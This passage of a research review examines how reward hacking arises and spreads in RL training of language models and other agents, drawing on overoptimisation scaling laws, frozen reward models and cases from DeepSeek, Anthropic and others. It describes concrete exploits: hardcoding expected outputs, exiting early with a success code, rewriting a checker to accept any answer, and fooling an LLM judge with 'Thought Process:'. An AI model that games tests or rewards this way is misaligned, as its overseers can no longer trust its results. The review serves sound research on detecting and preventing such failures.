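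A flaw can also spread between prompts. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs of small Qwen models solving programming problems. The reward came from a set of tests with a deliberate loophole rather than from a learned reward model, but the training algorithm was again GRPO. One loophole let the model write its own test function. Another let it earn full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt.

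Deng and colleagues used some of these runs to build a simulator that tracks the chances of a correct solution, a hack or any other result on each prompt. It also estimates how reinforcing a hack on one prompt changes the chance of hacking on others. With the visible-tests loophole, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first. Programs that listed the expected answers were much rarer but eventually dominated training. One of the prompts with the greatest estimated influence on others had produced a program of this kind. A likely reason is that listing answers works on almost any problem, so successes on many prompts reinforce the same trick, whereas a wrong program that happens to pass is specific to one problem.

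Some models seem to move more readily than others from exploiting one flaw to exploiting related ones. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on 13 kinds of programming exploit and testing them on 13 new kinds. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

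### Where training ends up under a KL penalty

The growth equations above leave out the KL penalty, which makes it possible to calculate an end point, the distribution that training would reach if it could run to completion. With R for the proxy reward and π₀ for the starting policy, training maximises

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. This means that R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every response, so

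π*(y) is proportional to π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation. Dividing the formula for one response by that for another gives their relative frequency at the end point, as He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, do for image generators:

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π₀(a) / π₀(b)) × e^((R(a) − R(b))/β)

Suppose that a flaw starts with probability p and scores Δ points more than all other responses, which tie. Its odds at the end point are about p × e^(Δ/β), so it makes up more than half of all responses when

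Δ > β ln(1/p)

With β = 0.1 and p = one in a million, the threshold is about 1.4 points. A flaw at one in a trillion would need 2.8 points. The final share rises sharply around the threshold. For the one-in-a-million flaw, a lead of 1 point gives a final share of about 2%, and a lead of 1.6 points gives 90%.

In the sky example, the page of "Rayleigh" scores 3 points higher than the good answer but starts out 100 million times rarer. At β = 0.1, the page needs a lead of 1.84 points to become more common than the good answer by the end point. With its 3-point lead, it would make up more than 99.99% of responses there. At β = 0.2, it would make up about 3%.

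The end point can't be used to infer how long training takes to reach it. Even if the page is certain to dominate eventually, it can become rarer throughout a run of realistic length. A developer who stops early may therefore see only the improvement from the good answers, while a longer run with the same reward model and β could expose the flaw.

Real training may also miss the calculated end point. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, when β is small, language models tend to collapse onto a few high-reward responses instead of spreading over all of them as the formula requires. Learning to write one successful response is much easier than reproducing the right mixture. The version of GRPO that He and colleagues use also keeps the penalty as a separate term, outside the normalised advantage, so normalisation can magnify a small lead well beyond what the threshold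 assumes.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO with a KL penalty and rewards of 0 or 1. It finds that the probability of success can have several fixed points, which depend on the starting model, and that success on every attempt is almost always one of them. Success here only means earning the reward, so a policy at that fixed point could be one that exploits a flaw every time.

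### What brings a flaw forward?

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, reports a direct test of starting frequency. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest. In each run, stories earned extra reward for containing one particular word, which the prompt never mentioned.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
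|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

"Copper" was 25 times rarer than "forgotten" at the start but took only about four times as long. If p is the starting frequency, it would have taken 25 times as long with time proportional to 1/p, and about 2.3 times as long with time proportional to ln(1/p). This suggests that the rest of the story helped rare words considerably. "Tuesday" was half as common as "copper" and took more than twice as long, which fits 1/p better. But the starting frequencies are all multiples of one in 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story.

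The other words in the stories show some of this shared structure. Rewarding "Tuesday" raised the share of stories containing "iron" by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The policy seemed to move towards a kind of adventure story in which a weekday would fit. Rewarding "copper", which already fitted into forest stories, changed the other words very little.

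Prime Intellect concludes that no flaw is rare enough to be safe. The experiment supports this only for words that the model used at least about once in 640 stories. At 128 rollouts per step, 100 steps produce 12,800 rollouts, which would have only a 1.3% chance of containing a word that occurs once in a million stories.

A flaw can also spread sooner when the real task gives the policy little to learn from. In further runs, Prime Intellect asked for short texts that met a list of rules and secretly rewarded the word "silver". The word reached half of the responses after 77 steps when the policy could steadily improve on seven of the rules. It took 47 steps when the only rule was one the policy already met, and 38 when responses earned the visible reward only by meeting every rule, which the policy almost never managed.

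Adding a rule against words containing the letter "v" made "silver" spread more, even though the rule should have discouraged it, apparently because the rule made the visible reward harder to improve. The score differences that "silver" caused between rollouts peaked within two steps of the word's takeover. This is expected, because a reward that each rollout either gets or misses varies most when about half of them get it.

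Deng and colleagues found a similar effect from the order of the prompts. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the loophole. Onset came earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other orders. They suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions are left to compete with the hacks. They used the simulator to help choose four orders that delayed onset by 97% on average, compared with four standard ones.

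More rollouts per prompt also led to earlier onset. Deng and colleagues point to the better chance of discovering a rare hack. Another reason may be that, under the advantage formula, a lone high scorer gets a larger advantage in a larger group (3.87 in a group of 16 and 7.94 in a group of 64). GRPO averages over the group, so each rollout counts for less in a larger one, but even allowing for this, the two effects together roughly double the expected push on a rare flaw when the group size goes from 16 to 64.

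The learning rate also affected the onset. A higher rate of hacking before training did not always mean an earlier onset, and timing varied widely between runs even with identical settings. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset in five others of the same kind, they were off by 24% on average. The simulator, fitted only to runs with a smaller model, was off by 11%.

Some flaws take so long to surface that researchers give up. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit and trained Qwen 3 models on them by reinforcement learning. The models learned the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompts told them to look for exploits. The model family can't be the whole explanation, because Deng and colleagues saw widespread hacking in smaller Qwen 3 models. Training may have been spread over too many kinds of exploit for any one of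 them to get enough reinforcement.

The starting policy can also determine which flaw surfaces. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to cheat on number puzzles through reinforcement learning alone, usually by changing the target number to one it could reach. A 7-billion-parameter version cheated only after earlier fine-tuning had introduced the behavior. It then rewrote the checking program to accept any answer, and it cheated up to about 96% of the time, against 60% for the smaller model. Reasoning before answering may also help a model find a flaw sooner. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) added a bonus for the word "absolutely" to a learned reward model. Models that reasoned first exploited the bonus sooner than models that didn't, though both ended up using the word almost all the time.

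### Why exploration finds good responses and flaws alike

Developers often want a policy to sample unusual responses during training, because it cannot find better answers by sampling only its most likely ones. The simplest control is the sampling temperature. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution over each next token, and temperatures below 1 sharpen it. If a flawed response requires five unlikely choices in a row, each with a 1% probability against a single alternative at 99%, its probability at temperature 1 is one in 10 billion. Raising the temperature to 1.2 makes the response about 43 times as likely, and lowering it to 0.8 makes it about 300 times less likely.

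A rare excellent response with the same token probabilities would benefit equally. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains the choice of temperature on the same reward as the responses, and this improved reasoning in its experiments. With a flawed reward model, training this way could raise the temperature wherever that leads to responses the reward model overrates.

Temperature matters less when the flaw is easy to reach. In an experiment from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), the reward was based on the policy's uncertainty about its own tokens. Training collapsed to short responses at temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

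More aggressive exploration may also make the onset more sudden. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) classified 24% of its agents' reward hacking cases as sudden. The share was 34% for A3C, an algorithm that explores aggressively.

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. This slows the usual narrowing of the distribution, so training can keep sampling rare responses for longer. It also makes the KL threshold less sharp, so a flaw whose lead is too small for a majority can still gain a larger share. Suppose a flaw starts at one in a million and scores 1 point higher than the one common response, with β = 0.1. The flaw's final share is about 2% without an entropy bonus and about 13% with a bonus whose weight is also 0.1, although the lead needed for a majority is the same in both cases.

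Curiosity bonuses reward novelty. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) trains separate explorer models that earn extra reward for correct solutions that differ from earlier ones. With this method, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.9% on five mathematics tests, compared with 45.6% after ordinary training and 47.3% after four times as many ordinary training steps. Adding a novelty bonus directly to the policy's reward made results worse.

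The explorers earned their bonus only for correct answers, which a program can check. If a learned reward model replaced that check, the explorers would look for new responses with high scores, including those that exploit a dormant flaw. *CDE* (2025), another curiosity method, caps the bonus in proportion to the original reward and reduces it during training, because unlimited exploration can reward unfamiliar but poor answers. The cap limits the bonus for wrong answers when the original reward is reliable, but it would allow a larger bonus for a response that a reward model greatly overrates.

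Novelty can also be a sign that a score is unreliable. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Yu, Wu and Block trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal representation of typical responses, so its errors are larger on unusual ones. They subtracted this error from the reward, whereas a curiosity method would add it. They tested this with best-of-N sampling on school mathematics problems. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the subtraction, it peaked at 82.6% and was 81.1% at N = 512.

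The subtraction helped because many of the unusual responses that scored highly in this experiment were wrong, but it would also penalize an unusual response that deserved its score. He et al. describe the same conflict for the KL penalty, which restrains reward hacking but also keeps the policy away from good outputs that the starting model rarely produces. In their small simulation, a strong penalty prevented the reward from rising, and a weak one let the policy collapse onto too few kinds of output. Giving extra weight to outputs that were both high-scoring and different from the others led the policy to a high-reward region that the starting model almost never reached. That region was good in the simulation, but the policy would have moved there just as readily if the reward had been wrong.

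## What do controlled experiments show about flaws that were there all along?

In theory, a policy can improve for a long time under a reward model with serious errors. Researchers can test this by keeping the reward model fixed and changing the policy. If one policy does well under the reward model while another earns high scores with poor behavior, the second has reached an error that the first did not. The policies in these experiments differ in their starting point, length of training, size, or what information they have about an exploit beforehand.

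### New agents, old reward models

The earliest experiments used video games, whose built-in score can stand in for the true reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on comparisons between one- to two-second clips of play, while a policy learned from the reward model's scores. The researchers normally collected new comparisons throughout training, but in one variant they collected them only at the start. On Pong, a table-tennis game, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

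The researchers attribute this to the policy's behavior drifting away from what the early comparisons covered, so that the reward model captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses most points, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones. A reward model that rates an endless rally as highly as a won point does little harm to a player who can't yet sustain a rally. However, the experiment changed the timing of the feedback rather than training two policies on one fixed reward.

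Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran that test a year later. They trained agents on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 comparisons per game, most of them made by a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. A finished reward model should make learning easier, but in none of the games did the new agent do significantly better than the original agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, with the game score collapsing while the predicted reward rose dramatically.

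The original agents also started to exploit errors at times, but new comparisons then covered the bad behavior and corrected the scores. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. Each frozen model had learned from all those corrections and still had loopholes, presumably because the corrections covered only the exploits that the original agents happened to try. The published curves show one run for each of the three games. Exploration is unusually hard in all three, and the other six games showed no such collapse.

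Few researchers repeated the test until McKinney, Krueger and colleagues made it the main subject of *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot must run forwards. They kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the original agent trained while the comparisons came in, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each training length, they produced ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. The original agent performed better when it trained for longer, but the new agents trained on the resulting reward models performed worse.

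With 8 million steps, most comparisons were between two examples of good running. A new agent starts out moving at random, which was rare in that reward model's training data, so the model's scores may have been a poor guide for learning to run from scratch. The flaw would have affected a beginner while staying dormant for a skilled agent. A policy can therefore expose an error by behaving differently from the previous one, even if it isn't stronger.

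McKinney and colleagues found such an error in a smaller task, a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms connected by a narrow gap, where the agent should stay in the inner room. The grid was small enough for the researchers to plot the learned reward for every cell. The original agents spent most of their time in the inner room, so the comparisons provided little information about the outer one, and some reward models scored cells there higher than any in the inner room. New agents trained on a single reward network sometimes did much better than the original agent, but almost as often they did much worse, with a true reward near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, the falsely high scores shrank and every new agent did at least as well as its predecessor.

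These tasks and their true rewards are simple. In another small grid, training the original agent for longer did not harm the new agents. McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the failures in more complex games have the same cause.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a better result for rewards that researchers had corrected with feedback. New policies trained on these rewards from different random starting points reached near-optimal performance in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control. But the glucose policy got worse when it trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward. So a reward can work for newly trained policies and still contain a flaw that appears only with longer training.

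Language models show a partial parallel. Besides the mismatch between reward model and policy described earlier, Malik and colleagues found that PPO results dropped significantly when the reward model's training prompts differed from those in the PPO run. However, they measured performance on other benchmarks, so the drop could come from a weak training signal rather than an exploit.

### How the gold score rises and falls

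*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as one policy trains for longer. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-N sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

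They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-N, the divergence follows from N alone:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The gold score starts at zero by definition. With g for the coefficient that governs the early gain and h for the one that governs the later harm, the fitted curves are

best-of-N: gold score = d (g − h d)

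reinforcement learning: gold score = d (g − h ln d)

Both coefficients differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = g/(2h), where its height is g²/(4h), and returns to zero at d = g/h. The table shows these values for invented coefficients, with g = 1 and h = 0.25 or 0.2.

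| N | KL divergence | Gold score, h = 0.25 | Gold score, h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

With h = 0.25, the best N is 147. Sampling 60,000 responses gives a worse answer on average than sampling 16, even though the proxy score is higher. Lowering h to 0.2 raises the best N to about 1,400.

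The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(g/h − 1). With g = 0.6 and h = 0.25, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 16, where the gold score is 1.01. Whatever the coefficients, the formula gives 61% of the peak score at twice the peak distance and zero at about 2.7 times that distance. In these experiments, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps when there was no KL penalty, so a developer who trains for twice the ideal time loses more than a third of the improvement. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the gold score at a given divergence stayed the same, so the penalty acted like stopping early.

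Larger proxy reward models had a smaller h, which makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, g hardly changed with the proxy's size. In the invented example, reducing h from 0.25 to 0.2 would move the peak from a KL divergence of 16 to 55.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

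### Is the decline a sign of dormant flaws?

Ordinary noise can make a proxy disappointing without making the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Selecting responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold score rises by

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

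for each point of proxy score. If the variances are equal, every extra proxy point brings half a point of gold, no matter how far the selection goes. The gold score never falls.

The observed decline needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses outside the reward model's training data, where a pattern that used to indicate quality no longer does. A dormant flaw would behave this way. The curves alone can't confirm this explanation, because noise with a different distribution could also produce a decline. They also average over many prompts, so they don't show which responses caused it.

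One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the process. The proxy had 12 million parameters.

| N | Answer that the proxy ranked first | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
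| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy would have scored the tornado answer higher than the sponge answer from the beginning. The error had no effect with ten samples because the tornado answer was not among them.

The last row shows a weakness of the method. The right answer is a sponge, but the gold model gives the pothole a higher score. A gold reward model is also a learned scorer, so it can have dormant flaws, and the experiment treats its mistaken scores as true quality. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the gap between their gold labels and what people want.

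### What later work adds to the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, so the gold score still rises and then falls without a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements of the responses stood in for the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve.

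Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the gold scores of different responses are independent. If training data contain M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of K, then

gain in gold score ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2sM)))

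where σ is the standard deviation of gold scores and s is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the limit, because the comparisons contain no further information about which responses are good. The logarithm grows very slowly. With s = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%, and doubling the data justifies an increase in K of about 0.7.

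They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, choosing among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxies, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, though ln M itself explained 99.0%. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The experiment included no policy training, so all the responses came from an unchanged language model. The theory also explains only why the gold score stops improving. A false peak in the reward model, like the one in the outer room of the grid, can make the score fall well below that limit.

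The curves also don't show what the policy is doing when the scores separate. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined this with two equally accurate proxy reward models. Neither checked facts, but one gave high scores to confident details and the other to signs of diligence. Across three model families, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score, which levelled off. Depending on the proxy, the policies learned either to invent details about things that don't exist, in 97% to 100% of tests, or to deflect factual questions, in 67% to 98%. Equally accurate reward models can thus lead policies to quite different faults. The apology error described earlier surfaced in a similar way. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports that the policy kept exploiting it until training collapsed.

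Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of collecting fresh judgements and refitting the reward model during training. If k rounds split the distance d equally and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score rises by h × d × ln k. In the invented example, four rounds would raise it from 1.01 to 2.40 at d = 4. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, later studied such rounds directly. They found that overoptimisation tended to shrink from one round to the next. But with some ways of choosing each round's starting policy, training often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, so the assumption that every round starts afresh is too optimistic.

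### Do larger policies find more flaws?

A more capable policy might find exploits that a weaker one misses. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using nine flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. For each reward, they trained policy networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine rewards, more capable policies scored similarly or higher on the flawed reward but lower on the true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

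In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge with little disruption to other traffic. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations. A developer could not have predicted this from the smaller networks' results.

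Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. In the traffic simulation, finer control of the accelerator left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward.

Pan and colleagues also measured how closely the proxy and true rewards agreed, using 30 rollouts from each policy. The correlation was positive in most cases, even where reward hacking occurred, but it was lower for trained policies than for policies less than 1% of the way through training. A developer who checked the proxy on early behavior would have found the agreement reassuring.

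People wrote all nine rewards by hand, and several had obvious omissions, so the study provides little evidence about how often learned reward models contain such flaws. It also doesn't show whether a small network misses an exploit because it can't carry it out or because it hasn't found it yet. More training could expose the flaw only in the second case.

Results from experiments with language models are less alarming. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy reward model, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. They expected the larger policy to overoptimise sooner, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from training.

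*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) also found no consistent effect of policy size. Policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters attempted school math problems, and a frozen language model judged each solution without seeing the correct answer. The judges' errors were not dormant, since one judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training. After 100 steps, it accepted 86%. Its acceptance rate on new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Many accepted solutions were fluent and went wrong only at the end, such as one that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

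The quality of the judge mattered more. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted 47% of the same policy's wrong answers late in training. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy improved by about 5 percentage points, so the flawed judge had caused that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy made no detectable progress even with the correct reward.

These studies may differ from Pan's because their models had a different starting point. Pan's networks began with random behavior, and the smallest may never have had the capacity for the exploit. A pretrained language model of any of these sizes can already write a plausible wrong answer, so extra capacity makes fewer new kinds of error possible. This may not hold for exploits that require long planning or skilled tool use, which none of the language model experiments tested.

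A better search method can also expose an old flaw. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results, describes an agent trained to play NetHack, a complex dungeon game, using a reward model based on a language model's judgments of progress. The agent reached an unprecedented 40% success rate on one task by taking drugs in the game and hallucinating that it had reached the goal. Earlier algorithms had used the same environment without finding this loophole. The researchers suspected that their reward led the agent to explore more deeply and encounter rarer game mechanics, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

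### Policies that already know the exploit

In the experiments so far, the policy had to find the error itself. Anthropic researchers removed much of that search in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They first taught models about specific exploits, through synthetic documents in further pretraining or through instructions in the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on programming tasks from Anthropic's production environments, chosen because the exploits worked there. One exploit made a program exit early with a code that the test system treated as success. The models learned to use the exploits, although the environments had not been designed for the experiment.

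Giving the model documents about the exploit changes how often it tries it. Suppose an uninformed model would try the exploit once in 10 million rollouts, and the documents raise this to once in a thousand. In a run of 100,000 rollouts, the uninformed model has about a 1% chance of ever trying it, while the informed one would try it about 100 times. If the exploit then spreads, the experiment shows that the flaw existed and that training would reinforce it, but not that exploration alone would have found it in a run of that length. Testing that would take a matched run without the documents, long enough for a rare exploit to have a reasonable chance of appearing.

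Other results suggest that prior knowledge can make a large difference. EleutherAI's models, described earlier, learned exploits very slowly or not at all unless prompted to look for them. The larger model in the number-puzzle experiment cheated only after fine-tuning introduced the behavior.

Exploits that are harder to use also take longer to appear. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) planted a hint that gave away the answer to a problem. In the simplest version the hint was the answer itself, such as 12, and in harder versions the model had to calculate it from an expression such as 3 × 3 + 3. With the direct hint, the model earned close to the full reward within a few training steps. Each additional calculation delayed this, but every version ended near the full reward. A short run would have made the harder versions look much safer than they were.

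Real models may not need researchers to supply information about exploits, because papers, code and discussions on the internet already describe many of them. A model trained on such text may start reinforcement learning with some of that information. An exploit that an older policy almost never used could then be common in a newer one from the first step, even if the reward is unchanged.

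## Which flaws have surfaced in real training runs?

Developers sometimes report reward flaws that they found while training a model for some other purpose. The flaw can be in a learned reward model, in a language model that judges responses against written instructions, or in a training environment, which is a task plus what the policy needs to attempt it, such as files, tools and the program that computes the reward. Loopholes in an environment, like those in hand-written rules, are usually easier to fix than errors in a learned reward model. Some developers don't say what kind of scorer gave the faulty reward, which makes their cases hard to classify.

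### A learned reward model at DeepSeek

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained two models to reason at length before answering. For one of them, R1-Zero, the company used only rewards that a program could compute. The program compared answers to math problems with known solutions, ran the model's code against tests, and rewarded the required format. DeepSeek says it avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process.

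This caution makes sense given the size of the run. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, about 5.3 million in total. By the detection formula, a flaw that affects one response in a million has a 99.5% chance of appearing at least once in a run of that size.

The other model, R1, also had to write well and hold conversations, which no simple program can check. For these tasks, DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the company kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the data set so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favor long ones.

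These precautions address visible biases, but DeepSeek still ran into reward hacking. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, the company used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to hacking. A supplement to the paper documents hacking of the helpfulness model.

If each step used 512 rollouts, as in the first stage, 400 steps used about 205,000. A flaw that affects one response in a million has an 18% chance of appearing in that many rollouts, compared with 58% over all 1,700 steps. For a flaw that affects one response in 100,000, the chance falls only from nearly 100% to 87%, but the shorter period still gives the flaw less time to spread after it first appears.

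The KL penalty probably gave little protection. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 in the first stage and kept most of that stage's settings for the last one. At that value, a one-in-a-million flaw needs a lead of only 0.014 points to take over, according to the end-point formula.

A reward model can also end up scoring unfamiliar responses because of their length. DeepSeek trained its reward models on texts of up to 8,192 tokens but set no limit when using them. The safety reward model scored the policy's whole response, including the reasoning, and in the first stage responses could run to 32,768 tokens. It may therefore have scored texts four times as long as any in its training data. DeepSeek doesn't report any errors on these longer texts, but nothing in the training data would have prevented them.

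Training without a learned reward model does not seem to stop a policy from cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models on tasks that require tools and offer opportunities to cheat. R1-Zero, which had learned only from rule-based rewards, cheated in 13.9% of cases. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model but trained mainly on example responses, did so in 0.6%. The two models differ in all their training after pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Because the benchmark used new tasks, it also doesn't show that R1-Zero exploited its own rewards during training.

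### A judge that accepted empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of a training collapse. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions, using a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the smaller model's response, and answered YES or NO. The run was for research rather than a product, but the researchers did not plan the exploit.

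During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while the policy's KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, and it answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:". Nearly all the other responses were similar openings, such as a statement that it would solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

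Zhao and colleagues don't report how often, before training, the policy stopped after such a phrase, so it is unclear how rare the exploit was at first. It may have spread easily because it resembles good answers, which often begin the same way. Rewarding those answers makes the opening phrase more likely, and the policy then only has to learn to stop early.

The researchers then tested other judges with ten empty answers, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in several languages. They used five sets of questions, three of them mathematical. The table shows the share of empty answers each judge accepted and its accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that have a reference answer.

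| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one answer on one question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| The 7-billion-parameter model after ordinary judge training | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
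| The same model after the repair | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The flaw barely shows in accuracy scores. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge scores within about a point and a half of every other judge in the table except the small untrained one, yet it accepts two thirds of the empty answers. A benchmark made of serious attempts doesn't measure how a judge treats a response that contains no attempt.

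To repair the flaw, Zhao and colleagues sampled 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 judged responses. They had another model answer each question step by step and kept only the first sentence of each answer, typically something like "To solve this problem, we need to find the average." They labelled all of these sentences as wrong, added them to the original data and trained new judges on the combined set. None of the ten test phrases appeared among the added sentences, so the improvement carried over to empty answers that the judges had not seen in training.

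In the table, most of the small model's improvement came before the repair, when ordinary training on judged responses cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The extra fragments helped most in the worst cases, such as "Thought process:" on general reasoning questions, where acceptance fell from 10.9% to 2.0%. Even 2% can matter in training, because a policy could learn which questions the phrase works on. The repaired judges were also tested on fixed phrases, while a policy trained against them could search for new ones.

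Two simpler changes had mixed results. Asking the large Qwen judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts cut its acceptance of empty answers from 51% to 5% on one set of general questions, but raised it from 88% to 96% on school mathematics. Removing the question from the judge's instructions cut acceptance on school mathematics to zero. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's, which they can't do without seeing the question. Removing the question helped less on open-ended reasoning questions, where acceptance fell only from 62% to 50%. Judges also often need the question there to decide whether two answers agree.

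### Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT

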